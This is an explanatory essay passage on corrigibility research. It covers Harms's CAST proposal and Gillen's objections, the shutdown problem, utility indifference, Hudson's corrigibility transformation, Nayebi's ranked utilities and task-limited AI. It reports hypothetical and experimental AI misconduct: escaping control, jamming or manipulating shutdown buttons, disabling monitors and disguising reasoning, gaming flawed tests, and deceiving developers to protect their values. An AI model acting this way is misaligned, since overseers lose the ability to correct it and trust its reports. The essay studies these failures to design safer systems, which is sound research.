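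Harms expects a corrigible agent to be obedient, since an order is one way of correcting what the agent is doing. But he doesn't think obedience is enough. In his interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he described a principal who orders a shutdown without knowing that a spy in the server room is about to tamper with the system. A merely obedient agent would just shut down, while a corrigible agent would warn her before shutting down.

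The agent leaves moral judgement to its principal. Harms says that if she ordered a bioweapon, the agent should check repeatedly that she understood the consequences and then build it. He thinks misuse is probably the approach's greatest flaw. CAST is meant to limit the damage from designers' mistakes, but it offers little protection against a principal with bad intentions.

### Why Harms wants no competing goal

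Harms imagines a system that cares 99% about corrigibility and 1% about paperclips. It could help researchers remove its interest in paperclips, or it could try to escape and make as many as possible. Suppose that helping scores 0.99 and a successful escape scores 0.01 × V, where V is the value of the paperclips on a scale that gives perfect corrigibility a value of 1. If the escape succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt scores 0, the system does better to try when

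q × V > 99

With V = 1,000 and a 1% chance of success, q × V is 10, so the system helps the researchers. If it becomes capable enough to succeed half the time, q × V is 500, and it tries to escape even though it still cares 99% about corrigibility. Harms admits that nobody knows whether corrigibility would prevail in a real system, and he calls the whole project extremely dangerous. He wants developers to find and remove the other 1% while the system is still weak.

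He has the same worry about good values. An agent trained to be both corrigible and ethical would learn only a crude version of ethics, and it might deceive its developers to protect that version from change. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) raises a similar concern about Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. The constitution gives a lot of space to safety, but some passages seem to endorse Claude not being corrigible. Claude and humans may agree about what is good in the present world, but that gives little assurance that they would still agree about the results if a future Claude searched hard for improvements.

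### Why a near miss might be recoverable

Training is an imprecise way to give an agent a goal. Harms argues that because human values are complicated, an agent might learn most of them but leave out, say, humour. It would then protect its incomplete values from change, as an agent with almost any goal would. For example, an agent that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples might decide to make only paperclips, but it would still keep its interest in staples because they might later become easier to make.

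Harms thinks training is more likely to get close to corrigibility than to human values, because corrigibility is a simpler idea. Harms also thinks an agent that is mostly corrigible will let people make it fully corrigible. Suppose training produces an agent that accepts correction from wise adults but not from less competent people. Competent engineers could still repair that flaw.

The developers would first train the agent on examples of corrigible behaviour, then slowly introduce it to new tasks in a controlled laboratory. They would add any failures they found to the training examples and make the agent more intelligent only once they were confident in it. The agent might help by pointing out its own flaws, but the plan doesn't depend on this. Harms says that people could in principle study the finished system for centuries without ever running it.

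Eliezer Yudkowsky expects training to push agents away from corrigibility. As an agent gets better at solving problems, it learns to protect itself and its plans, because this is useful for almost any task. He compares corrigibility to an exception in arithmetic, such as making a system that has learned to add answer 555 to 222 + 222. The exception might hold reliably on familiar problems but fail on new ones. Harms called this perhaps the best argument against his proposal, though in 2024 he knew of no published experiment that demonstrated the effect. If the effect is strong enough, an almost corrigible agent will get rid of its corrigibility instead of becoming fully corrigible.

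### Close in behaviour, far apart in design

In late 2025 Harms accepted that the basin picture hides a serious difficulty. He credits Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with convincing him.

Developers can't directly adjust the behaviour of an almost corrigible agent. They change its parameters, training data or architecture, and a small change to any of these can have a large effect on behaviour. A small improvement in behaviour may also require a large change in design. Harms gives a hypothetical case in which neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. The developers would have a well-behaved agent that was hard to knock off course, but to improve it any further, they would have to switch to another architecture and build an almost entirely new mind. Harms thinks changes this large have a big chance of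 throwing the agent out of the basin.

Harms now regards it as a significant extra assumption that developers can always make progress through small adjustments, and he isn't confident that it is true. Christiano had asked designers to set things up so that the likely changes to an agent are safe, but neither he nor Harms shows how to do this when developers can't predict the effects of retraining.

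### When the visible errors run out

Gillen's other objection is that developers can't find every error by testing. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he describes a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to predict what large waves will do to rusty bolts.

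Developers test an AI system in a laboratory, where it has little control and hasn't thought much about how to improve itself. Its goals must still hold up after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers have no good theory of how those goals might change along the way. The easiest fix for bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour then disappears, but developers can't tell whether they removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. If they only taught it to pass the test, the error remains but is harder to notice, so it can last longer and do more damage.

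A nearly corrigible agent should report its flaws, but Gillen thinks it often won't know about them. In his examples from human psychology, one person doesn't notice a wish until it becomes achievable. Another follows an imagined mentor only on questions where they think the mentor knows more, and stops once they think they know better. Reading an AI system's written reasoning wouldn't expose this kind of desire before the system discovered it.

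A reader asked Gillen why an agent couldn't notice such a change as it began and report it while it was still willing to. Gillen agreed that an agent might, for example, gradually realise that its overseer knew less than it had assumed, and alert her. But he expects most changes to be too fast or too messy to catch.

Gillen concludes that repeated testing and patching is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong later, and he acknowledges that this method could lead him to overestimate or underestimate the risk. His argument that tests will stop being informative is stronger than his argument for near-certain failure, because it requires only that the tests can't detect some flaws.

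Harms accepts that useful feedback will probably run out long before an agent is robustly corrigible. He compares the developers to a mechanic whose engine has stopped making a grinding noise. The mechanic can drive the car to find out whether the fault is gone, but the equivalent test of a very powerful AI system might cause an irreversible catastrophe.

### What Harms still defends

Harms has also withdrawn his mathematical definition of corrigibility, because a minus sign in the formula could reward an agent for causing a disaster. He still thinks corrigibility is the least bad goal for anyone who insists on building a superintelligent system, although he would much rather nobody built one yet. He considers it simpler than human values and thinks developers might be able to recover if they narrowly missed it, whereas narrowly missing human values could be catastrophic. With a good theory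 of how minds work, developers might know which signs of trouble to look for, and corrigibility could give them time to correct their mistakes.

Harms and Gillen agreed on much of this when they debated the proposal. Gillen would also choose corrigibility over human values as a target. He said that developers who succeed at corrigibility can go on to correct other mistakes, whereas they would have to get human values right the first time. He was less sure than Harms that corrigibility is the simpler idea. He mainly objected to trying to reach it by finding flaws and patching them with current methods. Harms said his estimate of the chance of catastrophe would stay about the same even if the leading AI companies adopted CAST, because they would still lack the necessary theory.

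The concession weakens the case for CAST more than it weakens the case for preferring CAST to fixed goals. People can no longer count on a nearly corrigible agent to become fully corrigible. But an agent with a slightly wrong fixed goal has a reason to resist repair from the start, and Gillen's objections give no reason to think it is safer. Developers who patched that agent's visible faults would have the same trouble telling whether they had removed the cause.

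### Evidence so far

In October 2025 Harms told Wiblin that there had been basically no empirical research on corrigibility. Potham and Harms had published a plan to train models of different sizes for pure corrigibility and test whether it lasted, but they had no results. Harms also wanted someone to build a benchmark from short scenarios and ask many people what a corrigible agent would do in each. If their answers varied widely, he said, he would take that as evidence against corrigibility being a single coherent idea. Peter McCluskey, who supports CAST, had already seen some sign of this. In *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), he worries that people who try to describe corrigibility come up with a variety of concepts, many of which don't look like they would work.

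In 2026 Harms began managing a fund, started with McCluskey's money, that planned to award at least $200,000 for corrigibility research that year. An early round of prizes gave $27,000 to six researchers. Harms was still looking for more applicants, especially people working on corrigibility itself rather than just fitting it into their existing projects.

*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how far a single user instruction can move a language model from its preferred action, and applies it to twelve models from six providers. This is close to the benchmark Harms asked for, but it measures compliance with users, and a corrigible agent might rightly refuse a user whose request conflicted with its principal's wishes.

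There is also some evidence on whether training fixes causes or only symptoms. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training Claude to advise people about ethical dilemmas in chats cut its misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which it used tools and faced the dilemmas itself. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, as Gillen would predict. The success of the advice training shows that some training carries over to new situations, though the move from chatting to using tools is much smaller than the change he worries about.

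In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), AI agents found training methods that reduced measurable failures such as deception in small models. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. Gillen expects problems to emerge as a system becomes more capable and changes how it works, which makes that test especially important.

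Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, obtained corrigible behaviour without making corrigibility the only goal. The method starts with almost any goal and has the agent predict the reward it would get if it could block changes to that goal without giving anything up. The agent then pursues the predicted reward one step at a time, so it gains nothing by actually blocking the changes. The method worked in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the modified goal as a prompt. Because the agent keeps its original task, the result provides little evidence about the pure version that Harms proposes, but it suggests that an agent with another goal can be made to accept correction, at least in small tests.

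## Deference as a rule placed above any other goal

Some researchers want an agent to accept correction even if its goal is wrong. They keep the goal and add a separate part that makes the agent defer, as in Ryan Carey's proposal to hard-code a shutdown rule.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this kind of separation in *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper that shares its title with Christiano's later post. They doubted that uncertainty about what people want would be enough. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and expect to voice their own dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it has a reason to find out. But it will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop the drugging. As in Yudkowsky's argument about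 fully updated deference, the mistake is in a rule that the agent never doubts.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have written a utility function for the agent's task, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

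1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious solution is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent scores 10 for the task if nobody presses the button, there is a 50% chance that someone will, and it scores c for shutting down on command. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 5 + 0.5c. It could instead jam the button, which would reduce its score for the task to 9 but make that score certain. This is better than leaving the button alone if c is below 8. It could also alarm its programmers, which would raise the chance of a press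 to 90% and reduce its score for the task to 9. Its expected score would then be 0.9 + 0.9c, which is better than leaving the button alone if c is above 10.25.

A payment between 8 and 10.25 therefore works, but the range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating. If it loses only 0.1 by jamming the button or alarming the programmers, the payment has to be between 9.8 and 10.025. The right payment also changes while the agent works. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 30 from its task, a payment of 10 is far too low. Overpaying may be worse than underpaying, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm to get people to press it.

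In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) are less worried about this. They propose an agent that seeks shutdown, so that if it learned to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. They accept that it would have some incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem is not so serious.

Designers could also add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reply that the agent would then look for ways to influence its programmers that didn't meet the designers' definition of deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They instead want an agent with no incentive to deceive anyone.

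### Utility indifference

An agent is indifferent to its button if it expects the same utility whether or not someone presses it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch from one utility function to another that the agent keeps in working order but has no wish to press or block. Armstrong's method adjusts the payment for shutdown to match whatever the agent would otherwise have expected. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

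U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if someone does

where f = E[U_N given no press] − E[U_S given a press].

The agent calculates f separately for each first action it could take. If it wins the lottery, its compensation for shutdown rises too, so it still has no reason to jam the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it won't accept any loss on its task to make a press more or less likely. But they also prove that until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will press it. This causes two problems.

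Suppose the agent is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work, and the agent won't do it because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It therefore fails the fourth condition, even if U_S severely penalises machines that keep running.

The agent may also arrange for bad news to trigger its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10, and the agent receives 10 in compensation when the coin lands tails. It therefore builds the arm and fails the third condition. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever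 it got bad news, so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. They considered the machinery problem harder and suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet all five conditions.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's 2025 method also compensates the agent for accepting correction, but calculates the compensation differently. In his example, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a target. On the way it must pass a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. The designers want the agent to go straight to the target and stop if it receives a request. With an ordinary goal, it goes straight to the target but refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to disable the requests. If they reward it for accepting, it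 goes back over the tile to trigger more requests.

The transformation has three steps. The designers first let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. For each action, the agent then predicts how well it would do by its original goal if it refused all updates. Its new goal rewards it with this prediction whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

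R(action, refuse) = predicted score if it refuses

R(action, accept) = predicted score if it refuses + δ

Suppose the target is worth 10, the tile requests shutdown half the time, the detour costs 1 and δ is 0.1.

| Plan | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse any that arrive | 9 | 9 |
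| Disable requests first, accept any that arrive | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent's best plan is now to go straight to the target and accept requests, which was previously its worst plan. The agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal from change. Hudson proves that, until the first update request, the agent does as well on its original goal as an agent that never accepts updates. The result applies to any goal under which the agent's keeping that goal has no value in itself.

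This also removes the incentive in the coin example. If the agent refused updates, the arm would make no difference, and the agent would still expect 5. Its reward depends on that prediction, so it has no reason to build the arm.

Hudson's test with language models shows that the transformation changes little else about an agent's behaviour. He gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they did so in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. But they still cheated in 92% of runs. The transformation did not fix the original goal, but the models mostly let themselves be caught, which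 gives developers a chance to fix it.

The method has other limits. An agent with the new goal has no reason to sacrifice anything to block updates, but it also has no reason to avoid blocking them when doing so requires no sacrifice. Hudson therefore asks developers to ensure that any interference with the update system requires at least a small sacrifice from the agent. An agent can also do serious damage before anyone sends an update, or block updates as a side effect of something else. Whoever controls the update channel can replace a beneficial goal with one that serves private interests.

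Hudson adds a penalty for creating other agents that would resist correction. This would address the problem of the machinery on the building site, but it requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson doesn't fully define these actions, and suggests starting with those that train a neural network on a goal that resists updates.

### Nayebi's ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utility functions, weighted to put safety above its task. Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can meet all five conditions above in every environment. His proof uses environments where the agent can tamper with its own reward and the reward function mistakenly gives positive scores to some catastrophes.

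Nayebi uses a version of the off-switch game in which the assistant and the human each see only part of the situation. The assistant sends the human a message, then either disables the switch and acts, proposes an action and waits for an answer, or shuts itself off. The weights in the table are an example.

| Utility function | How it scores the assistant | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference, U₁ | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off | α₁ = 20 |
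| Switch access, U₂ | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | α₂ = 15 |
| Truthfulness, U₃ | +1 if everything in its messages is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 10 |
| Low impact, U₄ | 0 if it leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | α₄ = 8 |
| Task reward, U₅ | The value of the result, from −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum of these scores. To keep the ranking intact, the weights must get smaller down the table and also satisfy

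α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / c

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. The example weights satisfy these conditions if B = 1 and c = 0.5. Suppose the assistant waits, but also lies, has the largest possible impact and gets the worst possible result on its task. It scores 20 − 10 − 8 − 1 = 1. If it acts without approval, the most it can score is −20 + 10 + 1 = −9. Nothing it could gain on the lower rows would make up for failing to wait.

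By the single-round theorem, if the weights satisfy these conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the off switch working, sends only true messages and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can.

The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval and makes it wait instead. Each change raises the total by at least Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is 10 with the example weights. The original policy therefore wasn't optimal. Nayebi then replaces lies with true statements and high-impact choices with low-impact ones, which also raises the total.

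This removes the weakness that Neth found in deference based on uncertainty. With Nayebi's weights, the hotel assistant Rob would always ask, however confident it was and however often Alice made mistakes. But it would also ask about every small thing, like the household robot that needed approval for each mug and cushion.

Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human always says yes. The assistant defers perfectly, and the human loses 2 points. Nayebi has to make two assumptions to prove that the human benefits on average: that the human refuses whenever the evidence favours refusing, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

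### When the assistant learns the five functions imperfectly

Developers would probably have to train a system to estimate the five scores, and the estimates would contain errors. Nayebi proves that in a single round

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here, the assistant fails if it doesn't wait, lies or has an avoidable impact. The first error, ε_ctrl, is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible total. The second, ε_model, is the largest difference between the learned total and the true one in any situation. The other two safety margins are Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ and Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅.

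With the example weights, the margins are 10, 10 and 2, so the first bracket is 0.7. The chance of failure is at most 3.5% if both errors are 0.01, and at most 35% if both are 0.1. Once both reach 0.3, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the chance of failure.

The learned total can be too high or too low, but the error has to be small in every situation. The paper's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, which is a much weaker requirement because a system can be accurate on average and still make a large mistake in a rare case. The bound also doesn't protect against a sign error in the deference score. If training swaps +1 and −1, the learned total is wrong by 2α₁, or 40 with the example weights. An error of 2α₁ puts the bound above 100% for any weights Nayebi allows.

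A second theorem covers many rounds and allows assistants to create others with the same five functions. It requires every safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score possible in one round, where γ is the discount factor. Nayebi acknowledges that increasing the weight on deference can't achieve this if γ is 1/2 or more, and suggests capping rewards. But the requirement also applies to the low-impact margin, Δ₃, where no weights in the required order can satisfy it unless γ is below 1/9. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only very short-sighted assistants, which weight a reward now more than nine times as heavily as the same reward one step later.

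Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites an assistant's values. He proves that no computer program can tell, for every altered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. A program can feasibly check for violations over a limited number of steps.

Nayebi suggests that developers could measure deference by how likely a language model is to produce a stop signal, and truthfulness by comparing the model's statements with retrieved documents. In the February 2026 version, he adds that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models, and that developers still need good methods for learning the five functions.

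### A ranking in a written policy

Microsoft AI put deference first in a written policy for its own models, the draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it released for public consultation on 14 September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models.

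In Hudson's coding test, a model with the transformed goal usually leaves the monitor alone but still exploits the flawed tests. A model that followed Microsoft's draft policy would presumably leave the monitor alone, avoid exploiting the tests, and report that it couldn't complete the task.

Microsoft wants its 37-page draft code to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it released the draft, so there was no evidence of how well models would follow it. Because a written ranking also has no equivalent of Nayebi's weights, models will have to learn from training how firmly human control outranks everything else, and they may learn it imperfectly.

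### The rule has to be specified too

The main objection to all these proposals is that designers can get the rule wrong as well as the goal. They have to define "shutdown", "deference" and "human control", and an agent will follow the definitions they give it.

Soares and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Their analysis assumes that the programmers already have a good definition of shutdown, which they admit is unrealistic. An agent on a single computer can save its state and turn off the power. But if an agent is constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days after the order to stop. Telling it to preserve its ability to shut down above all else wouldn't work either, because it might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still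 shut down.

Nayebi's 2025 definition of a working off switch also contained a mistake. Under that definition, the switch works if pressing it leads to a shutdown state, but the shutdown states include every state that can follow a press. The switch therefore counts as working even if the assistant has cut the wire, and the score for switch access is always 0. The 2026 version corrects this by recording separately whether the assistant is on or off. The single-round theorem holds with either definition, because an assistant that waits leaves the switch alone. But an assistant that learned switch access from the 2025 definition would not have learned to protect its switch.

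His deference score also has a gap. It rewards the assistant for waiting for an answer, and the rules of the game ensure that a "no" stops it. A real assistant could wait, hear "no" and carry on, so designers would also have to score what it does after the answer.

The case for a separate rule is that it contains far fewer terms than a full account of what people want. Nayebi argues in other work that aligning an agent becomes intractable when it has too many objectives. Designers can also use the same definition of shutdown for a heating assistant and a coding assistant, so correcting it once can improve both. If designers specify the task incorrectly but the rule correctly, people can stop the agent and fix the task specification.

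If the rule is specified incorrectly, its high rank makes the mistake harder to overcome. Suppose an assistant would otherwise warn Alice that its plan will flood her basement, but its truthfulness function wrongly classifies the warning as false. With the example weights, the assistant would lose 20 points by sending the warning and at most 10 by staying silent (2 on its task and 8 for impact). It therefore asks for her approval without mentioning the flood.

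## Narrow targets that leave human preferences out

Some researchers would avoid the problem of defining deference by giving an agent a small job that doesn't refer to what people want. Such narrow jobs are the strongest case for outcome-based goals. Almost none of these researchers defend the broader plan of writing all human values into one fixed target. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "Sovereign" for an AI system that decides for itself what is good in the long run. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that aiming for a task-limited system instead of a Sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

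### What makes a goal bounded

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) looks for a system that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the universe with pink cars. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can achieve as fully as possible within a limited region of space, in limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task, because more effort always produces a better result.

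A goal can look like a limited task and still reward endless effort. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal has a place, a deadline and a maximum score, but the broomstick can't be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera might be faulty. If it is 96% sure when the cauldron looks full, another bucket might make it 97% sure, and the next 97.5%, so a broomstick that maximises expected utility keeps pouring.

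Arbital's remedy is to let the broomstick accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, so it can stop at 0.96. But flooding the workshop would also pass this test, so the designers still have to limit effort and side effects. They also have to limit every process inside the agent, because a broomstick that stops pouring may still have a subroutine that tries to maximize memory efficiency.

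### What a limit on the task achieves

Suppose Alice's heater is built to hold her room at 24 degrees for two hours and then switch off. She prefers 20, so she loses 16 points an hour, or 32 in total. If the heater instead kept the same wrong target until someone corrected it, with a 5% chance of correction each hour, she would lose 320 points on average. The deadline limits her loss even though the designers don't understand her preferences and she may not notice the error or complain. But the 32 points cover only the temperature. If the heater sets fire to the curtains, that damage remains after it switches off.

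Arbital gives further reasons to expect a task-limited system to be safer. Such a system can question its user before and during the work, and it needs only enough power for the job. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing the patients would be hard, but might still be simpler than describing everything people value. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky warns that limits on power are harder to design than they look, because more power helps with almost any goal and an agent can often derive a particular skill from more general ones.

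A task-limited system still involves deference, because people choose its tasks. Each task is fixed once set, but people can choose a different one next time. This lets them correct mistakes, but it also means that the temptation to misuse the system lasts for as long as they have it.

### The argument against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that designers should also try to keep knowledge of people out of the system. They use "human model" to mean any model of human preferences, behaviour or thinking.

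Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that people can't check a system's work independently if the system has learned what they approve of. They imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city, and whose designs look sensible when its developers test it on invented cities. If half of the designs are good, and the developers approve all the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, an approved design is good about 91% of the time. If the system has learned what impresses the developers, so that they approve 80% of its bad designs, the figure falls to about 56%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a higher score shows less about what the student knows.

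Leaving out human models doesn't fully remove this problem. Developers who reject suspicious designs and then rework the system may end up with a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure because it acts only between versions, while a system with a human model can adapt to its judges as it works.

If a bug makes a system pursue a goal without limit, they would prefer an abstract goal, such as solving puzzles, especially if the system might end up pursuing the opposite of what was intended. (For a similar reason, Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* advises against giving an early task-limited system a complete representation of human values.) A system that understands human psychology is also better equipped to hide its activities or manipulate people. And if a system cares about what people value, outsiders can extort concessions from it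 by threatening those things.

Two other concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and Bostrom calls mistreating such a model "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

The argument about checking is the most persuasive because it applies even if the system has no bugs and contains nothing that can suffer. It also shows a drawback of deference, since an assistant that learns to predict which hotels Alice will approve makes her approval weaker evidence that a hotel is good. But the argument works best when people can judge a system by its results. If they also want to correct how it reasons, it will learn something about them from their feedback.

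Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in an artificial virtual world to learn much less about people than one trained on human-made text and video. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they already have the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out. A narrow task limits what such a model is supposed to do, but it doesn't restore the independent check.

### Drexler's bounded services

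Eric Drexler proposes dividing work among many systems with bounded tasks. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service in his sense as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) are a collection of such systems that could together do almost any work.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses translation as its main example. A translation system turns one text into another, and then its task is done. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and chemistry. But if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it has no reason to spend computation on anything except translating. Drexler argues that a system can be highly intelligent without trying to preserve itself or gather resources, because those aims come mainly from goals that extend indefinitely into the future.

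He therefore shares Yudkowsky's interest in bounded tasks but doesn't want to ban human models. He would train models of human approval on news, fiction, law and advice columns, and use them to guide services. In this design, a deferential component can flag objections to a plan, while the component that carries it out has a narrow target. This loses some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want, but an engineer doesn't have to anticipate every objection.

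### Side effects require some human preferences

An agent with a narrow target still has to avoid doing damage elsewhere, and damage is hard to define without referring to people. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), Stuart Armstrong imagines scientists who announce a "low-impact" AI system. Three of its four possible outputs turn on coloured lights, and the fourth starts a nuclear war. The war is obviously not low impact, but it would count as low impact under a utility function that treated a yellow light in the room as an enormous disaster and ignored everything else.

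Armstrong argues that no agent has a low impact by every possible utility function, so the designers have to choose which effects count. Telling the agent to avoid irreversible changes doesn't help, because every physical action changes something irreversibly. An agent that crosses a room may leave the vases intact but disturb the air currents, and only human preferences explain why the vases matter more.

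This is a serious objection to leaving preferences out completely. But Armstrong also argues that choosing the effects that matter is strictly easier than describing everything people value. People who disagree about politics and morality can still agree that a robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases. One reader replied that an AI system might learn sensible categories without a formal definition, and so never mistake a yellow light for a disaster. Armstrong answered that designers would still need some account of which utility functions are reasonable. He makes the same objection to abstract definitions of corrigibility, so the objection doesn't favour deference over narrow targets.

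Yudkowsky's solution is to make the agent cautious in general. It would try not to affect anything needlessly and would report any large effects it expected so that its user could check them. It would sometimes avoid harmless effects or ask unnecessary questions, but it wouldn't have to predict exactly what its user would consider harmful. However, an agent that tried to minimise its impact without limit might take over the universe to do so.

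### Christiano's case for predicting the instructions

In comments on Arbital in December 2015, Paul Christiano argued that refusing to predict people sacrifices a lot for little added safety. If designers had a task-limited system that was safe because it regularly consulted a person, he would build a second system that consulted her only occasionally and otherwise predicted her answers. The second system could fail catastrophically only if the first would have failed too, or if it predicted her answers wrongly.

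Christiano expected most wrong predictions to do limited harm. A system doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to know that its user wouldn't order it to kill her. The original system, by contrast, needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision. If that person needs help from AI systems that also need people to make their decisions, the work could grow exponentially.

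Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the argument as long as the predictions were accurate, but doubted that they would be accurate when it mattered most. If a person would make a vital remark in about 1 of every 100 rounds of instructions, the best guess in any single round is that she won't make it. A system that always follows the best guess will never predict the remark, even though each prediction is reasonable. He thought it would be much easier to get a cautious system to make a burrito than to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making.

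Christiano's objection is strongest for work that involves thousands of decisions nobody has time to make. Yudkowsky's example suggests keeping a person involved in the few decisions that could do lasting damage. If designers can identify those decisions in advance, they can tell the agent to stop and ask, and it doesn't need to learn to predict the answer.

### Whether narrow systems are useful enough

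Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it isn't obvious how to use a system that knows nothing about people. Even their transport system needs some information about passengers. If it doesn't know how far people are willing to walk to a stop, the designers have to give it a maximum distance, and they may forget that some passengers use wheelchairs. Another AI system could help designers fill such gaps, but it would probably need a human model.

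More abstract tasks need less of this information. *Relevant limited AI* considers a system that may only output formal proofs of theorems it receives. A simple program in a sealed environment checks each proof, reports whether it is valid, and deletes it. It might be possible to contain such a system, but according to the page, finding one this limited that could still do something useful enough to prevent a catastrophe is an open problem.

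In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a restatement of his views from around the start of 2026, Drexler predicts that AI systems will increasingly deliver code together with proofs that it works. A proof checker provides the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because it rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive they are. But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so if the specification omits wheelchair users, a program that ignores them can still pass.

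### When small tasks add up

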